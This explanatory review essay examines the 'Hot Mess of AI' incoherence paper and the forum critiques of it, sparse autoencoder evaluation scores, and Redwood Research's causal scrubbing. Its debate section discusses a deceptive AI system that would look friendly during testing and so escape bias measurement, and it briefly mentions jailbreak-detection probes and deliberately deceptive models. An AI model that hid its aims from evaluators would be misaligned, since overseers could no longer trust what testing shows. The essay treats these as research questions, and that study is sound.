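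The clearest finding was that, on every kind of task, variance made up a larger share of the models' error when they reasoned longer or took more actions. Difficulty might explain this, since models reason longer about harder questions. To check, the team split the attempts at each GPQA question into a shorter half and a longer half. Accuracy was similar in both halves, but incoherence was much higher in the longer one.

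Telling a model to reason for longer, however, slightly reduced incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4. Length evidently does not cause incoherence by itself. A model may both reason for longer and answer less consistently on the attempts where it is unsure.

Averaging several answers helped more, because it divides the variance by the number of answers and leaves the bias unchanged. For Model B, averaging four answers would cut the variance to 0.0025 and incoherence from 50% to 20%. The team confirmed the pattern with o4-mini, using groups of up to 32 answers. Averaging is little help when an AI agent takes an action it can't undo, such as deleting a file.

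The results on model size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent than smaller ones on easy questions but more incoherent on the hardest ones. In a separate experiment, the team trained very small models (47,000 to 5 million parameters) to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. The larger models had less bias and less variance, but bias fell much faster with size, so incoherence rose.

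Hägele and colleagues concluded that making models larger would probably not eliminate incoherence. They suggested that future AI failures might look more like industrial accidents than the consistent pursuit of a goal nobody had trained for.

ICLR accepted *The Hot Mess of AI* for its 2026 conference. The abstract in the conference listing still uses the plain word "incoherence" and describes the models themselves, not just their errors, as becoming more incoherent, so the reviewers evidently did not insist on a different name.

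### Does the ratio match the word?

Forum readers quickly objected to the term "incoherence". On 4 February, RobertM (2026) argued in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* that the paper defined incoherence in a narrow technical sense but drew conclusions that depended on the ordinary sense. He imagined a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001, which would hardly ever make a mistake but would have an incoherence of almost 100%. He asked why that score should reassure anyone that the model would not pursue harmful goals coherently. At the other extreme, a broken model that always gives the same answer would count as perfectly coherent.

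Sohl-Dickstein agreed about the broken model. But he thought the nearly perfect one would put people in a much better position, because any goal it pursued without being trained to would probably differ between copies and change over time. This is plausible for the errors the tests detect. However, such a model would also be very capable, and the ratio gives no information about what it would do in situations the tests leave out.

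A commenter on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* cited a 1976 essay, "Artificial Intelligence meets Natural Stupidity", which warned that researchers build something out of mathematics or software, name it after a familiar human trait, study it, and then announce discoveries about the trait. The commenter thought incoherence was another case, because nobody had shown that the ratio and the trait were alike in the ways that matter. The objection was that the measure lacked construct validity.

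One of the paper's authors largely accepted this, saying that "coherence" had caused a lot of confusion and suggesting "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise term. The paper had not studied other kinds of coherence, such as whether a model's errors within a single response agree with each other. The difference matters for safety because a model could pursue a different wrong goal single-mindedly in each run. The ratio would then be high even though every run was coherent. David Johnston, who defended parts of the paper, thought such a system would be unstable, since a model that doesn't keep its goal between runs would probably not keep it throughout a long run either.

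*From drift to hot mess failures*, one of two later posts that tried to improve on the measure, proposed the name "test-retest stability" and a simpler score: the share of repeated runs of a task that don't end in the most common outcome. If seven runs out of ten pass, the instability is 30%. Unlike the ratio, this score is 0% both for a model that always passes and for one that always fails. LessWrong automatically rejected the post under its rule against AI-written text, but the post's name for the quantity describes it better than "incoherence" does.

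*The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argued that one score combined several different problems. A model may lose track of an instruction it read earlier, fail to look for information it needs, or understand the situation and still choose badly. The author expected forgotten instructions to explain most of the incoherence on long tasks, and suggested repeating the relevant instruction just before the model decides. If the error disappears, the model had probably forgotten the instruction. This would be a good experiment, but the author proposed it without running it.

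### Do longer tasks make models less consistent?

The finding about length withstood criticism better than the name did. RobertM thought the paper could have honestly reported that finding on its own, and Sohl-Dickstein described it as extremely robust. Critics disagreed about whether it showed anything interesting.

Incoherence could easily have fallen on harder tasks instead of rising, though one LessWrong commenter considered the rise obvious. The commenter argued that models make more mistakes on harder tasks but have no particular reason to become more misaligned on them, so random mistakes should account for more of the error. But a model that finds a question too hard may give the same wrong answer every time, which is bias. On a pass-or-fail test, incoherence falls when the pass rate drops from 50% to 5%.

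*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* raised a more serious problem with the comparison between shorter and longer attempts at the same question. A short chain of plausible reasoning may support only one or two of the possible answers, while a long chain may support nearly any of them. Longer attempts would then produce more varied answers because of the questions themselves, whichever model was answering. The post did not dispute the correlation, only the conclusion about models. Comparing attempts at the same question, as the team did, controls for the question's difficulty but cannot rule out this explanation.

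The critic found the gap by thinking through the design. None of the four posts that criticised or built on the paper reported rerunning its code or collecting new data, although Hägele and colleagues had released the code. The discussion therefore tested the paper's reasoning much more thoroughly than its calculations.

### From exam answers to future misalignment

RobertM also argued that the experiments had almost no bearing on superintelligent AI. Bias includes consistent errors caused by a lack of ability as well as those caused by pursuing a different goal. The small models in the optimisation experiment drifted away from the target because they lacked the ability to reach it, and they had no competing goal. The lower bias of larger models is therefore weak evidence about whether advanced AI would acquire one.

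Sohl-Dickstein found the distinction unclear. He also trusted measured trends more than thought experiments, because trends in models' loss have often held from tiny systems to powerful ones. That is a fair defence of measuring small models, but it is less convincing here because the relationship between size and incoherence changed direction between groups of questions, leaving no single trend to extend.

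They also disagreed about deception. RobertM complained that the paper practically assumed that AI systems would not hide their aims. Sohl-Dickstein answered that a deceptive system fits the framework easily, since it would consistently bring about an outcome its developers did not want, which counts as bias. RobertM told Johnston he was worried that such a system would look friendly during testing. Both points can be true, because the definition covers deception but researchers can only calculate bias from behaviour they observe. A deceptive system that cooperates in tests apart from a few random slips would appear highly incoherent.

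Another dispute was over the paper's mathematical argument that systems which optimise a fixed goal make up a vanishingly small part of all possible dynamical systems, so AI should not be expected to become one without considerable effort. RobertM answered with a passage by Claude Opus 4.5, which pointed out that the same is true of systems that write grammatical English, and training produces those anyway. Sohl-Dickstein agreed, and said his point was that developers have to work hard for almost every useful property. On that reading, the argument gives no reason to think coherence is harder to train than anything else.

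Johnston made the best case for the paper's relevance. One influential theory of misalignment predicts that as AI improves, it will become good at achieving things in general before it reliably learns what its developers want. Such a system should fail consistently, by competently doing the wrong thing, so failures that are mostly scatter count against the theory. He called the evidence "extremely weak", but was glad that someone had found a way to study the question.

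The paper also limited its conclusion, though the argument mostly passed over this. The team expected bias to dominate as a model becomes more capable if developers train it on a badly chosen objective, because the model will get better at pursuing that objective. The prediction of industrial accidents applies only to goals that nobody trained the model to have.

### What the summaries claimed

The original abstract stated that larger models were more incoherent "in several settings". RobertM accepted that this was technically true but called it selective, since coherence had stayed the same or improved with size in most of the experiments. He had first claimed that coherence improved in almost every experiment, but softened this after Johnston pointed out that it was wrong. With Gemma 3, another model family the team tested, incoherence fell with size on four of the five groups of questions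 and rose slightly on the hardest.

Sohl-Dickstein replied that the balance depended on how one weighed the experiments. He cited a three-panel chart in which two panels clearly linked greater intelligence to greater incoherence. But one of those showed the 2023 survey, and the other showed the tiny models imitating an algorithm. The third panel, the only one with measurements of real language models, was mixed. Counting panels gives the opinions of 11 raters the same weight as results from thousands of exam questions.

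He conceded much more about the accompanying blog post. He wrote that the team had put it together far more hastily than the paper, although more people would probably read it, and he apologised for the sloppy parts. By then the team had revised the post. They changed "incoherence" to "error incoherence" in most places and called the results "a piece of evidence" about future failures instead of "evidence". A heading that said scale does not imply "supercoherence" now refers only to errors. They also replaced a general warning about unpredictable AI with a note that the method needs tasks with well-defined answers, so it can reveal little about open-ended or hidden goals.

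The paper's abstract changed similarly and now describes the models' failures, rather than the models, as more incoherent. But the revised blog post by Hägele and colleagues still opens by contrasting incoherence with "systematic misalignment". On an exam question, systematic error may only mean that the model keeps choosing the same wrong answer.

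## Sparse autoencoders and the scores used to judge them

None of the critics of *The Hot Mess of AI* reported rerunning its code. In contrast, researchers quickly replicated the first results on sparse autoencoders, which break a neural network's internal activity into parts that people may be able to understand. They also shared their code and trained autoencoders, and in 2024 the largest AI companies applied the method to their own models. But some of the scores that encouraged this work can be nearly as high for a network that has learned nothing as for a trained one.

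### How a sparse autoencoder works

When a language model processes a token, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations, one for each neuron. Many neurons respond to a mixture of unrelated things rather than to one concept. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

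A likely explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own pattern across many neurons. This works because only a few concepts are relevant to any one token.

A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that researchers train to undo the mixing. It has a "dictionary" of features, usually many more than there are neurons, and each feature has a fixed pattern of activations. For every token, the autoencoder decides how strongly each feature is present, then rebuilds the activations by adding up the patterns:

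fᵢ = max(0, wᵢ · x + cᵢ)

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

Here x is the original list of activations and x̂ the rebuilt one, while fᵢ is the strength of feature i and dᵢ is its pattern, scaled to length 1. The autoencoder learns the weights wᵢ, the patterns dᵢ and the constants b and cᵢ by minimising:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activations, and the second penalises active features so that most features end up at exactly zero. The researchers choose λ to balance the two.

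Suppose a layer has two neurons with activations (3, 4), and the dictionary contains the patterns (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder can rebuild the activations perfectly with strengths of 3 and 4 on the first two patterns, or with a strength of 5 on the third alone. If λ is 0.1, the penalty is 0.7 for the first solution and 0.5 for the second, so training favours the single feature. Some later designs drop the penalty and keep only the k strongest features for each token.

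Either way, training rewards short and accurate descriptions of the activations. It never checks whether the network itself works with those features.

### What the scores measure

Nobody has a list of a real language model's true features to check a dictionary against, so researchers rely on indirect scores. The simplest is the number of features active per token. A smaller number is easier to interpret, and researchers usually aim for between 20 and 200.

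A second score, loss recovered, measures how much of a layer's usefulness survives when researchers replace its activations with the rebuilt ones. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, give a formula equivalent to:

loss recovered = (H₀ − H*) / (H₀ − H)

H is the model's normal loss in predicting the next token, H* is its loss with the rebuilt activations, and H₀ is its loss with the activations set to zero. If these are 3.0, 3.2 and 4.0, the autoencoder recovers (4.0 − 3.2) / (4.0 − 3.0) = 80% of the loss. The main dictionary in *Towards Monosemanticity* recovered 79%, and the largest recovered 94.5%. Bricken and colleagues regarded such figures as overestimates, because setting a whole layer to zero damages a model so badly that almost any replacement looks good.

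A dictionary could score perfectly on both sparsity and reconstruction and still explain nothing. If it had one entry for every list of activations that ever occurs, it would need only one active feature per token and would reconstruct every list without error.

The third score, automated interpretability, is meant to detect this. A language model reads passages in which a feature is active and writes a short description, such as "words for measurements". A language model then uses only the description to predict where the feature is active in other passages. The score is higher when these predictions are more accurate.

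Researchers usually report the average score over a random sample of features. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, pointed out in 2025 that this can mislead, because a feature active on one token in a million counts as much as one active on one token in ten. A dictionary with thousands of easily described features for particular word pairs could have an excellent average even if a few hundred uninterpretable features accounted for nearly all the activations. They recommended also reporting an average weighted by how often each feature is active.

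### The 2023 papers

In December 2022, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge posted an interim report on the Alignment Forum in which they used sparse autoencoders to recover known features from artificial data. Two teams then applied the idea to language models. Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues released *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* as a preprint in September 2023, and a conference later accepted it. Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity* on its own website on 4 October.

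A member of the first team wrote in *Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours* that both teams were pleasantly surprised to learn of each other's work, which served as a form of replication. The teams studied different parts of the models, and both found features that were easier to interpret than neurons. But both had adapted the same automated interpretability method, so a flaw in it could have misled both teams.

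Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic published their paper without sending it to a journal or conference. They invited outside researchers, with whom they had already discussed early results, to publish comments on the same page as the paper. This let readers see what a named expert thought of the work, which few journals offer, but it also meant that the authors chose their own commenters, which is a drawback.

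The experiments used a very small language model with a single layer of 512 neurons. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on eight billion lists of activations, and concentrated on one with 4,096. Their best evidence concerned individual features. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training text but 81% of the tokens on which one feature was active, and no single neuron behaved similarly. Removing the feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic. The team also trained a second model from a different random start, and its dictionary contained a close match (correlation of 0.91). They acknowledged choosing features like this one because such features were easy to test.

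For a fairer sample, one author scored 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which. On a 14-point scale, the median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons.

As a control, Bricken and colleagues also shuffled the model's weights, which destroyed what it had learned, and trained a dictionary on the result. Human scores were still higher for the real model. When Claude predicted which words each feature would make more likely, it was right 74% of the time for the real model and about half the time for the shuffled one. But the shuffled model had the higher median on the automated score for when features were active. Many of its features responded to a single token, such as "file", which made them trivially easy to describe.

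This was a clear warning about the score later researchers used most, but Bricken and colleagues reported it only in an appendix. In the main text, they mentioned the shuffled model's single-token features and concluded that training gives a model's activations a richer structure than the text alone would.

### Replication and shared code

The comments on Anthropic's page include a replication by Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher. He trained an autoencoder on a different one-layer model and wrote that the core results seemed to replicate. Six of the first eight ordinary features he looked at seemed interpretable, though he did not call this a rigorous study. He released two trained autoencoders, a tutorial and some training code he described as rough.

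He also found that more than half of his features were hardly ever active, and that almost all of these detected the same thing. On one input, 95% of them were active at once. Bricken and colleagues had not reported this, but Anthropic's researchers discussed it in a later note on their Transformer Circuits Thread, because such features use up most of the capacity in very large dictionaries.

Other checks caught differences in procedure. Two researchers on a forum got different reconstruction results for the same published dictionaries. Logan Riggs, who had worked on the Cunningham paper, noticed that one had tested passages of 128 tokens and the other passages of any length. The results matched when the lengths were equal.

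These replications confirmed that the method produced readable features and made it easier to use. They did not test whether the method would also produce them from an untrained network.

Labs quickly scaled the method to larger models in 2024. In a progress update, Google DeepMind's interpretability team named this scaling as one of its two main goals, and it later released a large set of sparse autoencoders for its open Gemma 2 models. Anthropic moved from a one-layer model to an eight-layer model and then to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, and OpenAI trained autoencoders on GPT-4. In another note on the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's researchers reported interpretable features in the eight-layer model but no clear evidence that these were the "true features".

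Meanwhile, researchers kept proposing new autoencoder designs. According to Karvonen and colleagues, most of this work mainly measured whether a design rebuilt activations more accurately with the same number of active features. A shared library called dictionary_learning made such comparisons easy. It later made criticism easier too, since a sceptic could train an autoencoder on a mid-sized model in about 12 hours on one graphics processor.

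### Readable features from untrained networks

In January 2025, Heap, Lawson and two colleagues at the University of Bristol repeated the null control on much larger models in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They used Pythia, a family of open models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and trained autoencoders on each normal model and several randomised versions. One version replaced every weight with random noise of the same average and spread, and another was the model before any training.

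A further control used the trained model but replaced each word with fresh random numbers. A word then had no consistent effect on the activations, so there should have been nothing to interpret.

For each autoencoder, they sampled 100 features and asked a language model to describe them. The language model then had to distinguish passages in which the words that activated a feature were marked correctly from passages in which they were not. On the largest Pythia model, the results for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while those for the random-input control were close to chance. The gap between trained and randomised versions was wider for the smallest models. Loss recovered was not useful for this comparison, because a randomised model predicts text very badly with or without its real activations.

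Untrained networks can have readable features, possibly because text is already sparse, with any given word absent from most passages. Suppose a layer's input is x = Dz, where D contains the patterns for all the words and z records the few that are present. Multiplying x by any matrix W, even a random one, gives Wx = (WD)z. This changes the patterns but not z, so an autoencoder can still find a few active features that correspond to words. Heap and colleagues showed with small artificial examples that this could happen, and that random networks might even make their inputs sparser, but they did not establish which effect mattered more.

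The trained and randomised networks differed in ways the average score did not reflect. In the trained model's later layers, features responded to a wider range of related words, such as phrases about economic development. Features of the randomised models mostly responded to a single word, such as "papers" or "tasks". Heap and colleagues therefore concluded that a high average score does not show that autoencoders have learned something from a trained model, but they did not conclude that autoencoders learn nothing from one.

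The paper's original title was *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, which could be read as a criticism of the method. The new title identifies the scores as the problem, which fits the evidence better.

Heap and colleagues also cited *Towards Monosemanticity* as showing that automated scores could distinguish trained from random one-layer models. That is true of the test based on a feature's effects, but the appendix reports the opposite for the test based on when features are active. Heap and colleagues seem to have overlooked this warning, even though they were running the same kind of control.

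### Eight scores instead of one

In March 2025, Karvonen and colleagues released SAEBench, a set of eight scores, and applied it to more than 200 autoencoders of seven designs. Most of the analysis used the two-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2. A large machine-learning conference later published the work.

The eight scores include loss recovered and automated interpretability, but others are closer to tasks a researcher might care about. One measures "absorption", in which a feature fails to activate on some of the inputs it seems to represent because more specific features activate instead. For example, a feature for words that start with S might be active on 95% of them but miss the rest. Another score, called RAVEL, tests whether changing a few features can make a model answer that Paris is in Japan while it still answers that Parisians speak French.

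Accurate rebuilding was not a good proxy for usefulness, because the designs that did best on it did not do best on other measures. The Matryoshka design was slightly worse at rebuilding activations but came first on five of the eight scores at the usual numbers of active features. Larger dictionaries improved both loss recovered and automated interpretability, but worsened absorption in most designs. A team that optimised the traditional scores could therefore have made its autoencoders worse for other purposes without noticing.

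Several of SAEBench's scores require labelled concepts, which cover only a small part of what a model represents, and some of its results are noisy. Matryoshka's advantage on one important test disappeared in a smaller model. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledged that simpler methods beat autoencoders on several tasks, but kept these tasks for variety. They chose not to combine the eight results into one number because any choice of weights would be arbitrary.

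### Comparisons with simple probes

SAEBench mainly compares autoencoders with each other. The obvious baseline for testing whether any of them is better than an older method is a linear probe. A researcher builds a probe by collecting activations for labelled examples, such as harmful and harmless requests, and fitting a weighted sum of the activations that separates the two groups.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared ordinary probes with probes built from autoencoder features. They chose difficult conditions in which they expected the features to help, but the ordinary probes performed better on average in every condition. In an accompanying forum post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they called the results "substantially more negative" than those they had posted a few months earlier. They had repeatedly found a promising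 advantage for autoencoders that disappeared once they looked hard for a strong baseline. Few earlier studies had made such comparisons.

Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a similar test on a safety problem, detecting whether a user wants help with something harmful. They used 4,046 examples for training and 3,850 examples from different sources for the hardest test. The hardest test included unfamiliar jailbreaks (prompts that try to get round a model's safety training) and harmless requests that looked harmful, such as a request for synonyms of key words in a dangerous instruction.

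Autoencoder probes did worse than the ordinary probe on this unfamiliar material. The researchers had expected them to do well, because a probe that uses only a few meaningful features should be less likely to rely on accidental patterns in the training data. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the ordinary probe scored above 0.999 even on the hardest test. No single autoencoder feature could fit the training data well. A combination of about 20 could, and it was almost perfect on familiar material, but it still did worse than the ordinary probe on the unfamiliar examples.

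The autoencoders caused part of the trouble by discarding relevant information. When the team trained an ordinary probe on the rebuilt activations, its score fell by 0.002 on familiar examples and by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. Further training on chat data closed only about half the gap between the feature-based probes and the ordinary one.

The comparison had limits. The baseline was so close to perfect that an autoencoder could at best have tied it. The team had also used autoencoders to find and remove flaws in the training data, which probably helped the ordinary probe. Harmful intent may also be a blend of many concepts in the model rather than a single one, in which case even an ideal dictionary would have no single feature for it.

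Smith and colleagues did not think the result alone would have justified a change of direction, but it agreed with other negative results on probing, removing knowledge from models and steering their behaviour. They reasoned that if autoencoders were a large advance, it should not be so hard to find tasks where autoencoders beat simple methods. They speculated that the field had invested too much in autoencoders.

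The team had released this work as notes that it did not consider suitable for a paper. The result might have stayed inside the company if there had been no forum to post them on. Some of the most damaging tests of sparse autoencoders came from people who had wanted them to work. Nanda, for example, had replicated Anthropic's work in 2023 and helped to spread the method, and he co-wrote the notes, SAEBench and the study by Kantamneni and colleagues.

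### Dictionaries that barely learn

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (February 2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues randomised parts of the autoencoder, whereas Heap and colleagues had randomised the network.

The first test used artificial data built from 3,200 known features. Each data point was a list of 100 numbers made by adding up about 20 of those features. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, four leading sparse autoencoder designs captured about 71% of the variation in the data, but three of the four recovered only 7–9% of the true features, almost all of them common.

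TopK, which keeps the k strongest features, recovered 43% of the features, and nearly all of them when every feature was equally common. Good results on artificial data may not carry over. Heap and colleagues had mostly used TopK too, and its scores did not distinguish trained networks from random ones.

Korznikov and colleagues then trained autoencoders on real language models, restricting one part of each autoencoder. One version had fixed random patterns and learned only when to use them. Another had random rules for when each feature was active, and learned the patterns and an activation threshold. A third could adjust its random patterns, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its starting point, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

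The third version almost matched fully trained autoencoders. It scored 0.87 to their 0.90 on automated interpretability, 0.69 to their 0.72 on identifying a concept with a single feature, and 0.73 to their 0.72 on RAVEL. Some of its features had sensible descriptions, such as words for kindness.

These figures are less damning than they look, because the restricted autoencoder in the third version is not really random and had plenty of room to learn. A pattern with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to another pattern at right angles to that starting point, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. By comparison, two random patterns in the main model tested, whose activations have 2,304 dimensions, typically have a similarity of only about 0.02.

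The version with fixed random patterns is a stricter test, and some scores pass it better than others. In one comparison, this version captured 58% of the variation in the activations, while the fully trained version captured 85%. On RAVEL it scored 0.57–0.62, against 0.72–0.74 for the fully trained version. Both scores evidently depend on something the autoencoder learns. But when identifying concepts with a single feature, both versions scored 0.70. With more than 70,000 features, some will match a given concept by chance.

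Korznikov and colleagues described their work as a criticism of the scores rather than a judgment of autoencoders. They proposed that anyone with a new design should show that it clearly beats the restricted versions. This comparison would take little effort and would at least have exposed the weakness of the single-feature test before SAEBench adopted it.

### The case for exploration

Defenders of sparse autoencoders can accept most of these results, because a probe finds only what its labels describe. A researcher using a probe must already know what to look for, whereas an autoencoder needs no labels and may reveal something nobody had thought of.

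In DeepMind's project, for example, Smith and colleagues looked at the features that best separated harmful from harmless requests and found one that seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless set contained questions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting question marks. They corrected the data and were unsure whether they would have noticed the problem without looking at the features. Kantamneni and colleagues similarly found a feature that identified grammatical sentences about as accurately as the labels in a standard dataset, because many of the labels were wrong.

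A dictionary used to find leads does not have to contain the network's true features. A bad lead wastes some time, and the researcher can confirm a good one by other means, as DeepMind's team did by looking at its data. High scores on a random network are therefore a less serious objection to this use than to a claim that the autoencoder has explained how a model works.

The evidence for the defence is still thin. Kantamneni and colleagues got similar insights from an ordinary probe by running it over a large body of text and reading the passages that activated it most strongly. DeepMind's discovery was also more about a dataset than a model. In other studies, researchers used autoencoder features to remove a bias from a classifier and to find undesirable preferences in a model trained on human feedback. But as *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* points out, each of these studies examined a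 single example in detail, with baselines that varied in rigour. The argument for exploration also applies to dictionaries that take less compute to train, perhaps including the partly random ones that Korznikov and colleagues trained.

The laboratories had begun to diverge by 2025. Anthropic was still working on better ways to train dictionaries in January, when its *Circuits Updates* (2025) included a note on the subject. Its authors included Cunningham, whose team had developed the method in parallel two years earlier. Google DeepMind's team gave fundamental research on autoencoders a lower priority and turned to subjects such as comparing models before and after a change and studying models that researchers had deliberately made deceptive. It kept autoencoders as one tool among several, mainly for investigating unexplained failures, and was willing to return to the fundamental research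 if someone made significant progress on their main flaws.

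## Causal scrubbing, a test published only as forum posts

Most scores for sparse autoencoders assess single features or the accuracy of the rebuilt activations. Researchers also want to test explanations of how the parts of a network work together to produce a behaviour. In December 2022, the AI safety group Redwood Research published causal scrubbing, a general test for such explanations, in four posts on the Alignment Forum. The test replaces all the network activity that should not matter if the explanation is right, then measures how much of the network's performance remains.

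Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues also set out the method in a PDF report, *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, but users posted their results and objections on the forums. Within months, Redwood had given up interpretability research.

### Swapping what should not matter

Researchers had usually tested an explanation by setting the activations in part of the network to zero, or to their average, and checking whether performance fell. Redwood Research objected in its main post, *Causal Scrubbing*, that the rest of the network may never normally receive such values, so performance can change for reasons unrelated to the explanation. The team instead used activations from the same network's run on a different, randomly chosen input. These values are realistic but carry no information about the current input.

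The post illustrates the method with a small network that receives three numbers. According to the explanation, part A checks whether the first number is greater than 3, part B does the same for the second, and part D outputs "true" if either check succeeds. Under the same explanation, the third number and another part, C, are irrelevant.

Suppose the input is (5, 6, 7), so the right answer is "true". The algorithm starts at the output and works backwards:

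1. D should behave the same way on any input with the answer "true", so the algorithm draws one at random, say (8, 0, 4). Here A's check succeeds and B's fails.
2. For A, any input that starts with a number above 3 should do. The algorithm draws (4, 9, 1) and keeps only the 4. It fills A's other two places from a random input, since they should not matter to A.
3. For B, it needs a second number of 3 or less. It draws (9, 2, 6), keeps the 2, and fills the other places at random.
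4. It runs C on yet another random input.

The network then computes its answer from this mixture. If the explanation is right, the answer is still "true", although nothing in the mixture came from (5, 6, 7). If A in fact depends on the third number, some of the answers will be wrong. The researchers repeat this for many inputs and convert the average loss to a percentage with the loss-recovered formula used for sparse autoencoders, (L₀ − L*) / (L₀ − L). Here, however, L₀ is the loss that counts as having explained nothing. In one of Redwood's tests, the normal loss L was 0.0003, the loss after the swaps L* was 0.52, and L₀ was 4.30, giving (4.30 − 0.52) / (4.30 − 0.0003), or 88%.

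An explanation in which everything matters allows no swaps, so it always scores 100%. The score therefore means little unless the reader knows how detailed the explanation is.

### Two tests by the authors

That 88% came from a small network trained to recognise whether a string of up to 40 parentheses is balanced. A balanced string has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, and each closing parenthesis comes after the opening one it matches. The string "())(" has equal numbers but the wrong order. Attention heads are the components of the network that move information between positions. The team thought that two of them did the counting and a third checked the order.

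The score rose to 93% when the team added to its explanation that the counting heads also check whether the string begins with an opening parenthesis. The team could not have told from the original 88% that this detail was missing. It then specified where all three heads got their information, and the score fell to 72%. A fall was likely because a more detailed explanation permits more swaps. The final version combined as many as 51 different inputs in one run.

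One of the authors later pointed out in the comments that this final explanation left the network with a worse loss than a "rock", meaning a model that ignores the string and always gives the same answer. About 26% of the test strings were balanced, and a model that always gave a 26% chance of balance would have a loss of 0.573, compared with 1.22 for the scrubbed network. That constant guess would score 87% on Redwood's scale. The score is so high because L₀ came from shuffling the right answers, and a network that is nearly always certain has a very high loss when the answers are shuffled. Loss recovered has a similar weakness when used to score sparse autoencoders.

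The author argued that the 72% was still meaningful, because the scrubbed network keeps the original's extreme confidence and so incurs a large loss on each mistake. But they agreed that the original post should have included the comparison. A critic replied that outsiders would not care about "worse-than-rock numbers" without a very thorough justification.

The second test concerned induction heads, which help a language model continue a repeated sequence. If "Dursley" appeared earlier in a text that now ends in "Durs", these heads help the model predict "ley". In the standard account, a head in the first layer records, at each token, which token came before it. A head in the second layer then finds the earlier token that followed "Durs" and copies it.

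Redwood's companion post, *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, reports the scores for a two-layer model. The model's normal loss on suitable text was 0.160, which rose to 0.213 when the induction heads ran on unrelated text. The team used the higher figure as the baseline, L₀. The standard account of induction heads recovered only 35% of the 0.053 difference, leaving a loss of about 0.194. Its three parts, tested separately, recovered 51%, 79% and 90%.

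The team then revised the account in steps to allow for information from several first-layer heads and for matches of up to three consecutive tokens. The score rose to 62%, then 76%, then 91%. The 91% version left the behaviour of some heads unexplained, so the team preferred a more specific one that scored 86%. The post's introduction gives 89%, an inconsistency that a careful reviewer might have caught. The 86% is not comparable with the 72% for parentheses, because the two tests used different kinds of L₀.

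Before publishing, the team asked some of the researchers behind the standard account to guess how it would score, and their guesses were roughly right. These researchers evidently knew that their account was a simplification, but readers of the original work might not have known this.

### How a false explanation can score 100%

Redwood openly described the method's limits in its posts. The method cannot distinguish two features that always occur together in the data. It permits a swap only if two inputs match exactly, which is awkward for continuous quantities, and some combinations are so rare that no second input exists. It can also approve a false explanation. In one parenthesis experiment, a more specific version unexpectedly raised the score from 77% to 84%. The team decided the improvement was not legitimate, because mixing more inputs had merely diluted a signal that the explanation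 did not cover.

Scheurer, Phil3 and colleagues (2023), in *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, examined such failures systematically, with code and computing power from Redwood. They built small artificial networks whose workings they knew, so they could check whether less accurate explanations got worse scores. At first they did. The team tried all 24 possible orders for a network that adds four digits in a particular order, and the explanations with more mistakes had higher losses.

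But they also found false explanations with perfect scores. In one example, a network should add up a list of numbers whose last entry is either 1 or −1, but always gives an answer that is 2 too high. The false explanation is that the network ignores the last number. Causal scrubbing may then replace that number with one from another list. If the other numbers are 3, 5 and 4, there are four equally likely cases:

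| Last number | Replacement | Right answer | Network's answer | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 13 | 15 | 2 |
| 1 | −1 | 13 | 13 | 0 |
| −1 | −1 | 11 | 13 | 2 |
| −1 | 1 | 11 | 15 | 4 |

With the swaps, the average error is still 2. Shuffled answers give an average error of 6, so the false explanation recovers (6 − 2) / (6 − 2) = 100%. But the error changed by 2 in half of the cases. Averaging the size of the change for each input gives 1 instead of 0, which exposes the mistake.

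Scheurer and colleagues therefore recommended looking at individual inputs, which Redwood's researchers told them they had already started doing. Scheurer's group expected cancellation to be more common when a network performs poorly, because the swaps then have more room to improve some of its answers.

In the comments on *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, one reader wanted to go further and compare the scrubbed network's outputs directly with the original's. A Redwood author objected that researchers often want to explain only average performance, and that the comparison would penalise an explanation for not reproducing random noise. The reader answered that a mechanism with no net effect on the test data might matter a great deal on new data. The reader's argument seems stronger for safety work, where the main worry is how a system will behave in new situations.

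A Redwood author also regretted presenting the method as a test of explanations. The method computes one demanding prediction that follows from an explanation, but a true prediction can follow from a false explanation. The author suggested letting an adversary choose the most damaging swaps that the explanation permits. One of the critics agreed that this would probably catch their examples, but expected it to reveal less about how wrong an explanation was.

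### The academic version of the idea

Redwood's main post compared causal scrubbing with several earlier techniques but left out the closest one, causal abstraction, which also matches a network to a simpler diagram and swaps in activations from other inputs. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* traces causal abstraction to an early analysis in 2020, with theory that built on a 2019 proposal by Beckers and Halpern. A reader pointed out the resemblance in a comment on Redwood's post. One of Redwood's authors replied that the algorithm was "pretty different", but another commenter thought the two differed only in how they implemented the same basic idea.

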